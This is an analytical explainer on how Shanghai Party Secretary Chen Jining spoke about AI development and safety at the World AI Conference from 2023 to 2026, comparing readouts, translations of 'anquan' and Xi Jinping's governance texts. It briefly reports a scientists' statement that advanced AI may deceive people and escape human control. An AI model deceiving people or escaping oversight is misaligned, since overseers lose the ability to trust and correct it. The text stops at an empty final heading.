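# Chen Jining on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference, 2023 to 2025

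## Who is Chen Jining, and what part did he play at each conference?

Chen Jining is a Chinese environmental scientist and politician who was the Communist Party Secretary of Shanghai, the city's top official, from October 2022 until November 2026. This made him the senior local host of the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main artificial intelligence event, which Shanghai holds every summer. He spoke about developing and governing AI, two aims Chinese leaders usually name together, in a speech at the 2023 conference and in later meetings with conference guests.

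Chen, who is 62, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Imperial College London. *上海市委书记陈吉宁被查，第四名中共二十届政治局委员落马* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the dates of his career. He became president of Tsinghua in 2012, environment minister in 2015, acting mayor of Beijing in 2017 and mayor in 2018. In October 2022 he joined the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body, and became Party secretary of Shanghai. So he came to AI as an administrator of science and large cities, with no background in the field.

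Chen is no longer Shanghai's Party chief. On 24 November 2026 Xinhua, the state news agency, announced in *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) that the Party's discipline commission and the state's supervision commission were investigating him for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". That phrase is a common euphemism for corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026), and for someone of his rank such an announcement generally means the end of a political career. The authorities gave no details, and Bishop (2026) wrote in *Another Politburo member goes down*, an issue of the China newsletter Sinocism, "We have no idea what got him in trouble." The announcement does not connect the case with AI. On 7 December the Party's Central Committee gave the post to Zhang Guoqing, according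 to Xinhua's *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing* (2026). Zhang, a vice-premier who made his career in the arms industry, took over after the post had been vacant for two weeks, according to Caixin's *人事观察｜中央政治局委员、国务院副总理张国清兼任上海市委书记* (2026).

### The conference and its organisers

Shanghai has held the WAIC every year since 2018. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named seven national co-sponsors for the 2023 conference: the state planning commission, the ministries of industry and of science, the internet regulator, the two national academies of science and engineering, and the national association for science and technology. The foreign and education ministries were also among the hosts in 2024, according to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO, 2024). That year the conference gained a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance.

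The foreign ministry's arrival coincided with a change in the event's purpose. A commentary in the Shanghai daily Wen Hui Bao (2024) described the first six conferences as devoted to development throughout, and the seventh as the first to carry the label "AI governance". This slightly overstates the change, because the city's plan for 2023 already gave the conference the job of "governance council", among others, and promised forums on AI governance and the ethics of science. But most of that plan concerned foundation models, chips, robots and trade, including plans to bring in more than 100 procurement tour groups, and governance was not yet in the conference's title.

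The event has also grown. The 2023 plan had over 400 exhibitors in a main exhibition of 50,000 square metres. In 2026 there were 1,117 exhibitors on 100,000 square metres, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended that year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). On the eve of the opening, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

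### Why his words there count as policy

Shanghai's Party Secretary ranks above the city's mayor and usually sits on the Politburo. Xi Jinping held the post briefly in 2007, and Li Qiang, now Premier, held it before Chen. When Chen spoke at WAIC, he spoke as one of two dozen people at the top of the Party, at an event that central ministries co-sponsor, and to companies with money at stake. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, watched officials and academics on stage in 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Sacks wrote that the speakers used "careful language" to signal broad ambitions and policy guidance, which companies will interpret and may gain from following.

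Speakers at the conference repeat one another's vocabulary. In 2025 Li Qiang called Shanghai an "AI highland city", according to City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025). A year later Chen Jie, a vice-mayor, told the main forum that the city wanted to become an internationally influential "highland for AI". We can't infer either official's private opinion from this shared phrase, and the same caution applies to Chen Jining. The points he chose to stress can be evidence of Shanghai's priorities, but they are much weaker evidence of what he thinks.

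### Readouts

Later accounts of Chen's remarks, and of Li Qiang's speeches, are mostly readouts, which are official summaries of what a leader said that a ministry, a city government or Xinhua publishes as news. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is typical. It paraphrases the speech in paragraphs that begin "Li Qiang said", "Li Qiang pointed out" and "Li Qiang stressed", reduces his proposals to three numbered suggestions, and quotes none of his sentences directly. It names several foreign guests but includes nothing they said, and it ends with a list of other Chinese leaders present.

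We can use the 2026 conference to check what such summaries leave out, because the authorities published Xi's address both as a readout and in full. The full text in People's Daily (2026) opens with the Dartmouth meeting 70 years earlier, where a group of young researchers first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence, and goes on to steam, electricity and the internet. The English readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits all of this, but the omission is minor.

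A more important omission from the English readout is the phrase "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, reported in the DigiChina collection that the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. The readout has only his weaker call to keep AI "always under human control". Only summaries of Chen's meetings are available, so a phrase missing from a readout is poor evidence that he never said it.

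### Anquan, and an older Party formula

Translation is also difficult because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means that a system does no harm through accident or its own faults, while "security" means protection against people who would attack or misuse the system, or against threats to a state. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its users works on safety, and an official who worries about foreign chips in a data centre works on security, but in Chinese both can call their subject *anquan*.

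Official English versions translate *anquan* sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security". A Chinese commentary on the 2024 conference, Xinhua's *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024), lists *anquan* between law and employment among the fields where AI raises new problems. The foreign ministry's English version of Li Qiang's matching list translates the word as "security", but later in the same readout, Li wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". In 2026 the ministry used "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. A count of how often a Chinese leader mentions "safety" in English therefore partly reflects translators' choices. It is better to look at which danger, if any, each sentence mentions.

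The same word appears in the Party formula "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Xi linked the two in 2014, when he presented his "holistic" approach to national security and described development as the foundation of security and security as the condition for development. His 2017 Party Congress report made coordinating them a major principle of government. The Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 devoted a part to the formula, covering food supply, energy, finance, workplace accidents and public order. By the time officials applied it to AI, the formula was already a general instruction to pursue growth while containing anything that might disrupt it.

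The English wording can also mislead. In the version of Li Qiang's 2025 speech that the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) published, Li calls on countries to "balance development and safety". If that line is based on the Party formula, "balance" is a slightly unfortunate word choice, because it suggests giving up some of one thing to get more of the other. The Chinese verb *tongchou* is closer to planning two things together, and the formula doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

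### His part, year by year

Chen was in office for four conferences, from 2023 to 2026. The table lists the opening ceremonies separately from his meetings with guests because some of his recorded remarks come from the meetings.

| Date | Occasion | Chen's role | Main speaker | Kind of text that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | WAIC opening | Gave a speech | Chen, among several officials and executives | Summaries of his speech |
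| 4 July 2024 | WAIC opening | Announced the Shanghai Declaration | Li Qiang | Readout of Li's speech; a press report on Chen's part |
| 24 July 2025 | Meeting with Geoffrey Hinton and other experts | Host | Chen, with his guests | City government summary |
| 26 July 2025 | WAIC opening | Took part; no speech on record | Li Qiang | Readout of Li's speech |
| 17 July 2026 | WAIC opening | Chaired the ceremony | Xi Jinping | Readout and full text of Xi's address |
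| 18 July 2026 | Meeting with Richard Sutton | Host | Chen, with his guest | City government summary |

The 2023 opening was Chen's first as Party Secretary and the only one at which he is recorded giving a speech of his own. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), from the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, includes a photograph of him giving it. The only central official it names is a vice-minister of industry, whom Chen far outranked. The other speakers included executives from Huawei and Microsoft, and Elon Musk by video.

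A year later the Premier attended, and Chen's role was reduced to making an announcement. According to Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, he released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a statement of China's position. The foreign ministry's readout of the same morning mentions him only in the last line, as one of two officials who "attended the above events", so this stock phrase can include someone who had a visible role on stage.

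Chen's role is hardest to establish for 2025. He again appears in the last line of the readout in Geopolitechs, this time as having "participated". City News Service named Li Qiang, the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, a French presidential envoy, the head of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and Hinton as speakers, but not Chen, so he probably gave no speech of any length. Neither account identifies the chair. Chen may well have chaired, as he did the following year, but that is a guess.

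Chen's 2025 remarks come from a meeting two days before the opening, when he received Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and other experts. *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), published by his own administration, the Shanghai Municipal Government, summarizes the remarks. Such a meeting is partly a courtesy, in which the host welcomes the visitors, praises the city and adds a line or two of policy.

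According to the official account, Xi gave the keynote at the 2026 conference and "Chen Jining presided over the opening ceremony". The next day Chen met Sutton, a Turing Award winner. The city's weekly digest, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026), covered the meeting in three short paragraphs. At the meeting, Chen spoke of AI serving humanity better, much as Xi had the day before. China Daily's report on that year's main forum also attributes remarks to "Chen", but this is the vice-mayor, Chen Jie, not Chen Jining.

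Protocol probably explains much of the change in Chen's role. He gave a speech when the guests of honour were company executives, made an announcement when the guest was the Premier, and chaired when it was the President. The lack of later opening speeches is therefore not evidence that he had lost interest in AI or its risks.

The record is enough to compare official phrases from his 2023 speech, from summaries of his meetings in 2025 and 2026, and from Xi and Li. It cannot show whether he gave safety more or less weight over time, because a speech to a full hall and a welcome to a Nobel laureate have different purposes, and a summary may not give each topic the same emphasis as the speaker did. The Shanghai Declaration can't be treated as a sample of his own words either, since he is reported to have released it but not to have written it.

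## What did he say about development and safety, and how did it change?

In July 2023 Chen Jining promised to put the whole city's strength behind AI. The last of his three commitments was to help improve AI standards, safety rules and ethical norms. Safety takes up a larger share of his recorded remarks from 2025, but he made those remarks to a few visiting experts, at least two of whom signed a warning about AI's dangers that same week. The remarks are therefore weak evidence that his priorities had changed.

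### The three commitments of 2023

The fullest account of Chen's 2023 speech is a Chinese-language report in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023), also known in English as Wen Hui Bao. It began on the front page on 7 July and ended on page 3, where Chen's promises on behalf of the city appear. The report condenses the speech, but the editors kept his "we" in this passage, which suggests that they stayed fairly close to his text.

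Chen's overall aim was to promote the "healthy development" of AI and make Shanghai an AI "highland" (高地) with more international influence. He then made three commitments, each of which starts with the verb *jianchi* (坚持), "to persist in", and combines aims that could conflict.

He began with 长期性和敏捷性, a long-term view and agility. The city would keep to its strategy and do groundwork that takes a long time to produce results. It would also set up a decision-making process that adapts to changes in technology and industry, so that it could correct its priorities in time. Both ideas concern industrial policy rather than rules for AI.

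Chen then turned to achieving breakthroughs in key technologies and building an open ecosystem (突破关键技术和打造开放生态). He promised to use the strength of the entire city (举全市之力) and to encourage new algorithms, chips, computing power and corpora, the large collections of text and other data that developers use to train models. The city would also open up more "application scenarios" (应用场景), real settings such as hospitals or factories where companies can try out their products.

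Chen addressed safety last, promising to "better coordinate" development and governance, and openness and security (发展和治理、开放和安全). He said Shanghai would hold to the idea of "technology for good" (科技向善) and help improve a system of standards, safety rules and ethical norms (标准体系、安全准则、伦理规范) so that AI would benefit humanity more.

In the newspaper's version, the commitment on safety has 55 Chinese characters, compared with 81 for agility and 107 for technology. These counts are only a rough guide to how long Chen spent on each, because the editors may have cut some more heavily than others. The difference in content is clearer, since he listed things the city would support with its resources under technology and documents to be written under safety.

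Chen's wording also departs from the standard Party formula, "coordinating development and security", by pairing development with governance and openness with security. In the commitment on technology, "open" describes an ecosystem and access to application scenarios. The *anquan* he paired with openness may therefore be the kind that opening up puts at risk, such as control over data, and "security" is probably the better translation. A few words later, *anquan* appears again in 安全准则, next to ethical norms, where "safety rules" sounds more natural. Neither reading is certain. The separation of safety from development is weak evidence that Chen was demoting safety, since he kept the formula's verb and added governance. He may have wanted a line with the same balance as the other two.

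None of the tools Chen named is a law. Chinese standards can be compulsory or voluntary, and ethical norms mostly depend on developers choosing to follow them. At the same ceremony, the organisers launched a centre for testing and validating large models. This was the closest practical counterpart to his promise, although Wenhui Daily did not connect the two. Chen did not mention any specific danger in this passage, such as false information, lost jobs, weapons or systems that escape human control. He may have mentioned some of these earlier in the speech, in the part that the newspaper covered on its front page.

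### What English readers saw

English-language reporters used only his lines about promoting AI. In China Daily, *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (He Qi, 2023) quoted Chen as saying that Shanghai needed to "leverage the power of AI to empower all industries more than ever before" and would work harder for AI's healthy development. *Shanghai in limelight as AI 'highland'* (Wang, 2023), published eleven days after the opening, quoted only his sentence about the highland. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality did not quote the speech, and said the presence of the city's leaders showed their determination to develop AI.

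In both China Daily articles, the discussion of risk comes from Elon Musk, who told the conference by video that there was "some chance of a negative future" and that AI needed regulation. A reader who knew no Chinese could easily have concluded that Musk was warning about AI while Chen was promoting it, and would have missed Chen's whole commitment on governance and security, including all three tools.

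Even the remarks that were translated into English could be misread. He Qi's quotation lists "efficient governance" among Shanghai's goals, meaning running the city well with AI's help, but the phrase looks like a reference to governing AI. In Chinese official language, the "healthy" in "healthy development" usually implies growth that stays within the rules, but in English the phrase sounds like plain encouragement.

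A Shanghai newspaper printed the safety line the next morning, and the reporters had room for only a sentence or two, so there is no need to suspect that anyone was hiding the line from foreigners. The city had also treated Chen's predecessor in much the same way.

### Li Qiang's speech of 2021 as a baseline

Li Qiang opened the 2021 conference as Shanghai's Party Secretary, two years before Chen did, so his speech is the best available measure of what someone in this post usually said. According to a long Chinese readout from the Shanghai news site Kankanews (2021), Li called on people to embrace the future warmly, "respond rationally" to risks, and coordinate development and security better. He set four priorities: a more connected open ecosystem, more active clusters of innovation, more widespread "super scenarios" for using AI, and 更加安全的敏捷治理, "safer agile governance". Xinmin Evening News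 (2021) printed all four as headline points.

| | Li Qiang, July 2021 | Chen Jining, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for the city | An AI "highland" with more international influence | The same |
| Development and safety | 统筹发展和安全 (coordinate development and security) | 统筹发展和治理、开放和安全 (coordinate development and governance, openness and security) |
| Guiding idea | 科技向善 (technology for good) | The same |
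| Tools | Laws and regulations, standards, supervision | Standards, safety rules, ethical norms |
| What should be agile | The governance of AI | The city's industrial policy |
| Position of safety | Last of four priorities | Last of three commitments |

Much of what Chen said about safety was therefore inherited. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, a Shanghai Party Secretary had spoken of technology for good and put safety at the end of the list. We can't treat that language or that order as a sign of how concerned Chen himself was about safety.

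His remarks on development had changed more. Li focused on the city's digital transformation and wanted Shanghai to open its platforms, data and application scenarios. Chen listed algorithms, chips, computing power and corpora, which is roughly what a company needs to build a large language model. More than 30 large models were on show at the 2023 conference, according to Wang.

Li and Chen differed less over safety. Li wanted a "Shanghai plan" of laws, standards and supervision, which he offered as a contribution to global AI governance. Chen kept the standards but replaced laws and supervision with safety rules and ethical norms, which generally bind companies less tightly. He also used "agile" to describe the city revising its industrial targets, whereas agile governance generally means that regulators revise their rules as a technology changes.

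English accounts of Li's speech are as one-sided as those of Chen's. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today!* (2021) summarised his hopes for the AI highland and for Shanghai as the world's best "testing ground", but omitted both the development-and-security formula and the priority on safer governance. Shanghai Daily's *The growing influence of AI stressed at WAIC opening* (2021) reports him saying that AI should drive the city's digital transformation. Anyone who compares Shanghai's leaders using only English sources will find less about safety than they said, and may mistake the first translated mention of it for a new policy.

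### One sentence in 2024

Only one sentence of Chen's remarks at the 2024 opening is on record, from his announcement of the Shanghai Declaration. According to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), he looked forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists, industry and others, and said that "joint actions will promote AI to benefit mankind". The sentence repeats the theme of benefit to humanity from 2021 and 2023 but doesn't mention risk or safety.

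The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which he was announcing, has plenty about safety. The English text from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office refers near the start to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics", and calls for promoting AI while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness".

The Wen Hui Bao commentary *平衡发展与治理，构筑AI时代商业文明人文理念* (Zhang, 2024) discussed the conference's new "AI governance" label and summed up the change as 发展与治理并重, equal stress on development and governance. Zhang's idea of governance is much wider than safety. The article briefly mentions made-up answers, forgeries, privacy leaks and copyright, then turns to the danger that poorer countries will fall behind. Zhang argued that the most urgent task of governance was to make development more balanced. Misuse of AI comes after that, and Zhang blamed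 it, too, on an excessive pursuit of profit. On this view, more governance can mean more development in more places, so the new label is poor evidence that officials had become more worried about dangerous systems.

Other people at the conference were more specific than Chen. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, told China Daily that only 1% of investment was going into AI security, which is more concrete than anything Chen is on record as saying at these conferences.

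### The meeting of 24 July 2025

The guests included Geoffrey Hinton; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads a research institute in Shanghai; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. The fullest English account is *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety.

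According to Concordia AI, Chen said Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety" and promoting "scientific innovation alongside safety governance". He also said he and his guests could build "a global governance framework for AI" together and steer the technology toward "a beneficial, safe, and fair future". The guests replied that opportunities come with challenges and that progress "must be balanced with safety".

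The Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary differs slightly from Concordia AI's account. In it, Chen starts by describing AI as "a strategic priority for Shanghai's development". The summary omits the line about coordinating development with safety and the guests' remark about balance. Instead, the guests praise the city's progress in innovation, industry and governance. Both accounts include the goal of a governance framework, which the city calls "equitable" and Concordia AI calls "fair", presumably translating the same Chinese word. "Coordinating development with safety" is almost certainly the Party formula 统筹发展和安全, which Li had used in 2021 and Chen had expanded in 2023.

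From 22 to 25 July, Shanghai also hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. The meeting ended with a statement, signed by both Hinton and Yao, that advanced AI systems may deceive people and "escape our control". Chen was therefore speaking to people who had spent the week discussing the worst things AI might do. Neither account of his remarks mentions him naming any of those dangers, and Concordia AI noted that the official summary did not specify which risks the group discussed.

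### Changes of emphasis and changes of audience

Chen's emphasis seems to move from industry in 2023 to safety in 2025, but his audience also changed. In 2023 he addressed a conference of some 1,400 guests, many of them from companies, after seeing chips, humanoid robots and the Ant and Tencent stands on a tour of the exhibition. He could have emphasized support for business in 2023 to attract investment, and safety in 2025 because he was welcoming Hinton, without having changed his mind.

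That week Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, who told him that China "attaches great importance to both the development and safety of AI". Chen told him nearly the same thing, although he and Long held different posts in different cities. This suggests that Chinese officials generally paired development with safety when they spoke to Hinton in July 2025, and that any Party Secretary of Shanghai would probably have done so.

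So the larger share of his 2025 remarks given to safety is not evidence that Chen's views changed. Neither is the disappearance of standards, safety rules and ethical norms, since it is not surprising for a short summary of a reception to leave out such specifics.

The evidence for a change is slightly stronger on the international theme. In the part of his 2023 speech on page 3 of Wenhui Daily, Chen spoke about what Shanghai would do for its own industry. In 2024 he appealed to governments, and in 2025 he wanted a global framework. But by then the conference was officially a meeting on global governance, so its host could hardly avoid the subject. Li Qiang had also talked about contributing to global governance in 2021, when the event had no such title. Counting Li's speech, 2023 looks more like a dip than the start of a trend, and it may not have been a dip either, since Chen could have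 raised the theme earlier in his speech.

Chen's return to the standard formula in 2025 could be a real change in his wording. He had adapted the phrase for a prepared speech in July 2023. That October, the Global AI Governance Initiative worded the principle as 发展和安全并重, equal weight for development and security, and a provincial leader may then have had less reason to use his own variant. But people also use stock phrases in short conversations, and one instance isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

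The comparison between Li's 2021 speech and Chen's 2023 speech is the least affected by the occasion, because both men held the same post and were opening the same conference, and Shanghai media published both speeches as readouts. The tools they named still differ, with Li citing laws and supervision and Chen citing safety rules and ethical norms. However, the speeches came from two different officials, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, and the difference would have suggested a shift towards lighter regulation just as public worry about AI was growing.

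## How closely does his wording follow Xi Jinping's Initiative?

Chen's wording is close to Xi Jinping's, but it is usually closer to Xi's other remarks than to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Chen gave his 2023 speech three months before Xi announced the Initiative, and its passage on safety most resembles a speech on science that Xi gave in 2021. In 2025 Chen used a phrase from Xi's remarks to the Politburo that April. The Shanghai Declaration, which Chen announced in 2024, borrows heavily from the Initiative, but nothing suggests that he wrote it.

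### The Initiative

The Initiative is a short statement of principles addressed to every country. The Cyberspace Administration of China's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals.

The Initiative's introduction calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The same sentence mentions threats to world peace and a "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable" vision of security, language Chinese diplomats use for relations between states. So *anquan* here covers much more than whether an AI system behaves as its makers intended.

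The introduction also says countries should make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Later documents often translate the first and last of these terms as "safe" and "fair".

Two of the proposals contain slogans that Chinese officials now use constantly. Under the "people-centered approach", AI should increase human well-being "on the premise of ensuring social security". The Chinese phrase for "social security" here means the safety of society, not pensions. Under "AI for good", countries should obey international law, keep the technology from terrorists and organised criminals, and be prudent about military uses.

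The Initiative's proposals closest to what engineers call AI safety are about testing and control. They include a system for assessing AI by level of risk, "agile governance" that can respond quickly, and work by developers to make AI more explainable and predictable. The Initiative also says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not say how anyone would check this or what should happen to a developer who fails.

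Much of the rest of the Initiative concerns power between countries. It calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to. The Chinese text, but not the English, adds that suppliers should accept those countries' legal jurisdiction. The Initiative also calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, and opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It names no country, but the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022.

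The last proposal is for developing countries to have a stronger voice and receive more help. It also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international institution to govern AI. This commitment is cautious because a government can support discussions without agreeing to any particular institution.

### An earlier source for the 2023 speech

Chen spoke on 6 July 2023, before the Initiative was published, so any wording he shares with it must come from another source, unless he had seen an early draft or its drafters borrowed from him. The most likely source is Xi's (2021) address to China's leading scientists and engineers on 28 May 2021.

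Chen's commitment on safety contains the same elements, in nearly the same order, as a passage by Xi on global science governance. In that passage, Xi told his audience to coordinate development and security. He warned that science and technology are a powerful tool for development but can also be a source of risk, and he called for better laws, ethics-review rules and regulatory frameworks. He ended with "technology for good" and the hope that technology would do more to improve human well-being.

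| | Xi, May 2021 | Chen, July 2023 | The Initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and *anquan* | 统筹发展和安全 (coordinate development and security) | 统筹发展和治理、开放和安全 (coordinate development and governance, openness and security) | 发展和安全并重 (equal emphasis on development and security) |
| "For good" | 科技向善 (technology for good) | The same | 智能向善 (AI for good) |
| Benefit to humanity | 让科技更好增进人类福祉 (let technology better increase human well-being) | 让人工智能更好造福人类 (let AI better benefit humanity) | 促进人工智能技术造福于人类 (promote AI technologies to benefit humanity) |
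| Rules | Laws, ethics-review rules, regulatory frameworks | Standards, safety rules, ethical norms | Laws, ethical norms, accountability, testing by level of risk |

Chen's "technology for good" and the Initiative's "AI for good" differ in Chinese as well as in English. Chen used Xi's older version of the slogan, which has the word for science and technology (科技), while the Initiative has the word for intelligence (智能). He also kept Xi's verb for "coordinate" and the construction "let it better…", neither of which appears in the corresponding lines of the Initiative.

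Chen may not have taken any of this directly from Xi. Li Qiang's 2021 conference speech, given a few weeks after Xi's address, used both "technology for good" and the coordination formula.

The safety passage in Chen's speech leaves out the Initiative's more distinctive themes. It doesn't mention sovereignty, developing countries or the United Nations, which is unsurprising for a city official talking mostly about local industry. It also lacks the four qualities, and timing can't fully explain that. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted in a DigiChina forum on the 2025 Politburo session that Chinese leaders had already used "safe, reliable, and controllable" at a session in 2018, so Chen could have used three of the four.

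The fourth term, fairness, appeared with the other three by 23 August 2023, seven weeks after Chen's speech. That day Xi addressed the BRICS summit in Johannesburg, a meeting of large emerging economies. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2023), he called for governance frameworks based on broad consensus, to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". The Initiative partly repeats things Xi had already said, and it has almost the same sentence. The Chinese version of that sentence opens with "we reiterate" (我们重申), which marks it as a repetition, but the English version has "We call on all countries" instead.

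### The Shanghai Declaration

The Shanghai Declaration of 4 July 2024 is much closer to the Initiative than anything Chen is recorded as saying. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "the conference issued" it. The English text, published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, uses treaty-like phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide" but has no list of signatories, so it is unclear who agreed to it apart from the Chinese hosts.

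All four qualities appear near the start. One later sentence combines the people-centred approach, AI for good, and "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules", which the Initiative puts in three separate proposals. Both documents call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Both recommend testing by level of risk, ethical review of research, and the use of AI to prevent AI's own risks. They also give the same list of dangerous users: terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups.

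The declaration adds a good deal about everyday uses and effects of AI. Its unidentified signatories will "closely watch and mitigate" effects on employment, start by applying AI in manufacturing, logistics and mining, and use it in health care and care for the elderly. The declaration also has new passages on hacking, training professionals, and consulting the public through surveys and other means. It supports the United Nations as "the main channel" for governance, which goes further than the Initiative's support for discussions.

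The declaration also omits military AI and the word "sovereignty", although it does ask suppliers to respect local laws and social systems. It replaces the Initiative's attack on monopolies and coercive measures with a wish to "avoid technical barriers". The Initiative calls for AI to always be under human control, while the declaration uses the milder phrase "human decision-making and supervision". Some of these changes would make the text easier for foreign guests to accept, which may have been the purpose, but it is harder to see why they would have objected to human control.

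In his one sentence on record that day, Chen was also almost certainly reading out or paraphrasing the last paragraph of the declaration. That paragraph says that carrying out the declaration requires "our joint efforts" and looks forward to "positive responses" from governments, "sci-tech communities, industrial communities and other stakeholders". Chen's sentence is therefore hardly evidence of his own wording.

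### "Beneficial, safe, and fair"

When Chen met Geoffrey Hinton and other experts on 24 July 2025, he said he hoped to steer AI in a direction that was beneficial, safe and fair. The Initiative contains all three words, but not together. AI should develop in a way "beneficial to human civilization", while safety and fairness appear separately, as the first and last of the four qualities.

The words "beneficial", "safe" and "fair" do appear together in a report by the state news agency, Xinhua, on a Politburo study session of 25 April 2025. At these sessions, the Party leadership hears an expert lecture and then Xi's instructions. According to the report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Xi wants China's AI to develop "in a beneficial, safe, and fair direction".

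The Chinese phrase is 有益、安全、公平. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, translated 公平 in the same report as "equitable". The same translation would explain why the Shanghai Municipal Government has "equitable" where Concordia AI has "fair". Chen's source is therefore much more likely to be the April session than the Initiative.

Chen may have heard the phrase directly from Xi, since he was a member of the Politburo, the group Xi was addressing, although Xinhua did not list who attended. But by July he could have picked it up from almost any Chinese official source. On the day Chen met Hinton, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used all three words to describe China's hopes for the conference, according to China Central Television. A state research institute also used them in presenting CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety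 Commitments Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary promises by Chinese AI companies. A year later, according to China Daily, the same three words described the purpose of the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

According to the Chinese report, Xi applied the phrase to "our country's AI", but Chen and the foreign ministry later applied it to AI in general.

The April session was mainly about catching up. Xi called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and for a system of hardware and software that China could control itself. According to the Chinese report, China has "weak points" in basic theory and core technologies. A paragraph near the end covers "unprecedented risks and challenges". In it, Xi asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

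Wagner and Zhou wrote in the DigiChina forum that China's leaders had not called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a report. They still concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. The summaries of Chen's July meeting include the general direction given at the start of the Xinhua report, but not early warning or emergency response.

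### Xi's instructions to Shanghai

Four days after the session, Xi visited Chen's city. Xinhua's *Xi inspects AI industry in Shanghai, calling for its development* (2025) reports that he toured an incubator for more than 100 companies working on large models and called on Shanghai "to take the lead in AI development and governance". Although the call did not name Chen, it was in effect an instruction to him, and it covered governance as well as development.

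Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) reproduces a report from Outlook Weekly in which "a leading official" of Shanghai's Party committee says the city is "coordinating development and security" and advancing innovation and "security governance" together. Chen had told Hinton's group nearly the same thing a year earlier, in July 2025. The unnamed official may be Chen, who headed the committee at the time, or a colleague repeating the city's agreed line. Either way, wording that seemed suited to a safety-minded guest like Hinton also appeared in a domestic magazine article mostly about chips, computing power and start-ups.

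### Li Qiang and the Action Plan

Li Qiang's speeches as Premier also shift from the Initiative to Xi's newer remarks. In 2024, according to China's Foreign Ministry readout, Li cited the Initiative by name as one of China's contributions. He suggested that countries deepen cooperation on innovation, close the digital divide, and govern AI together so that it stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". These are the same three terms used in 2018. They leave out fairness, though Li addressed it separately by calling for cheap AI services and help for poorer countries.

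The topics Guo Jiakun listed for the 2025 conference repeated, almost word for word, the headings of Li's three suggestions from the year before.

In 2025 Li began with Xi's visit to Shanghai that April, and the readout that Geopolitechs translated does not mention the Initiative. Li described AI as a public good for all humanity, as Xi had at the April session, and said people should remain in control of it however it develops. He then proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials had not dropped the Initiative, though. *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He Yin, 2025), a People's Daily commentary, called the conference "a major step" in advancing it.

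The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference released the same day, combines language from several of these texts. In the Geopolitechs translation, the opening contains the same four qualities as the Initiative. The plan describes the United Nations as "the primary channel", which matches the Shanghai Declaration, and the safety section's call for emergency response resembles Xi's remarks in April. Safety is the tenth of the plan's thirteen sections.

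Most of the plan's new proposals are about building and using AI. It proposes standards for AI's energy and water use and more sharing of open-source software, and it calls on governments to set an example by using AI in public services. Its new safety proposals are to share information about threats and do more research into how models work. The Initiative's line about permanent human control is missing here too, though Li had made the point in his speech that morning. Chen's recorded remarks that week overlap with the plan only in very general terms, such as safety, fairness and a shared framework for governance.

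### Three explanations

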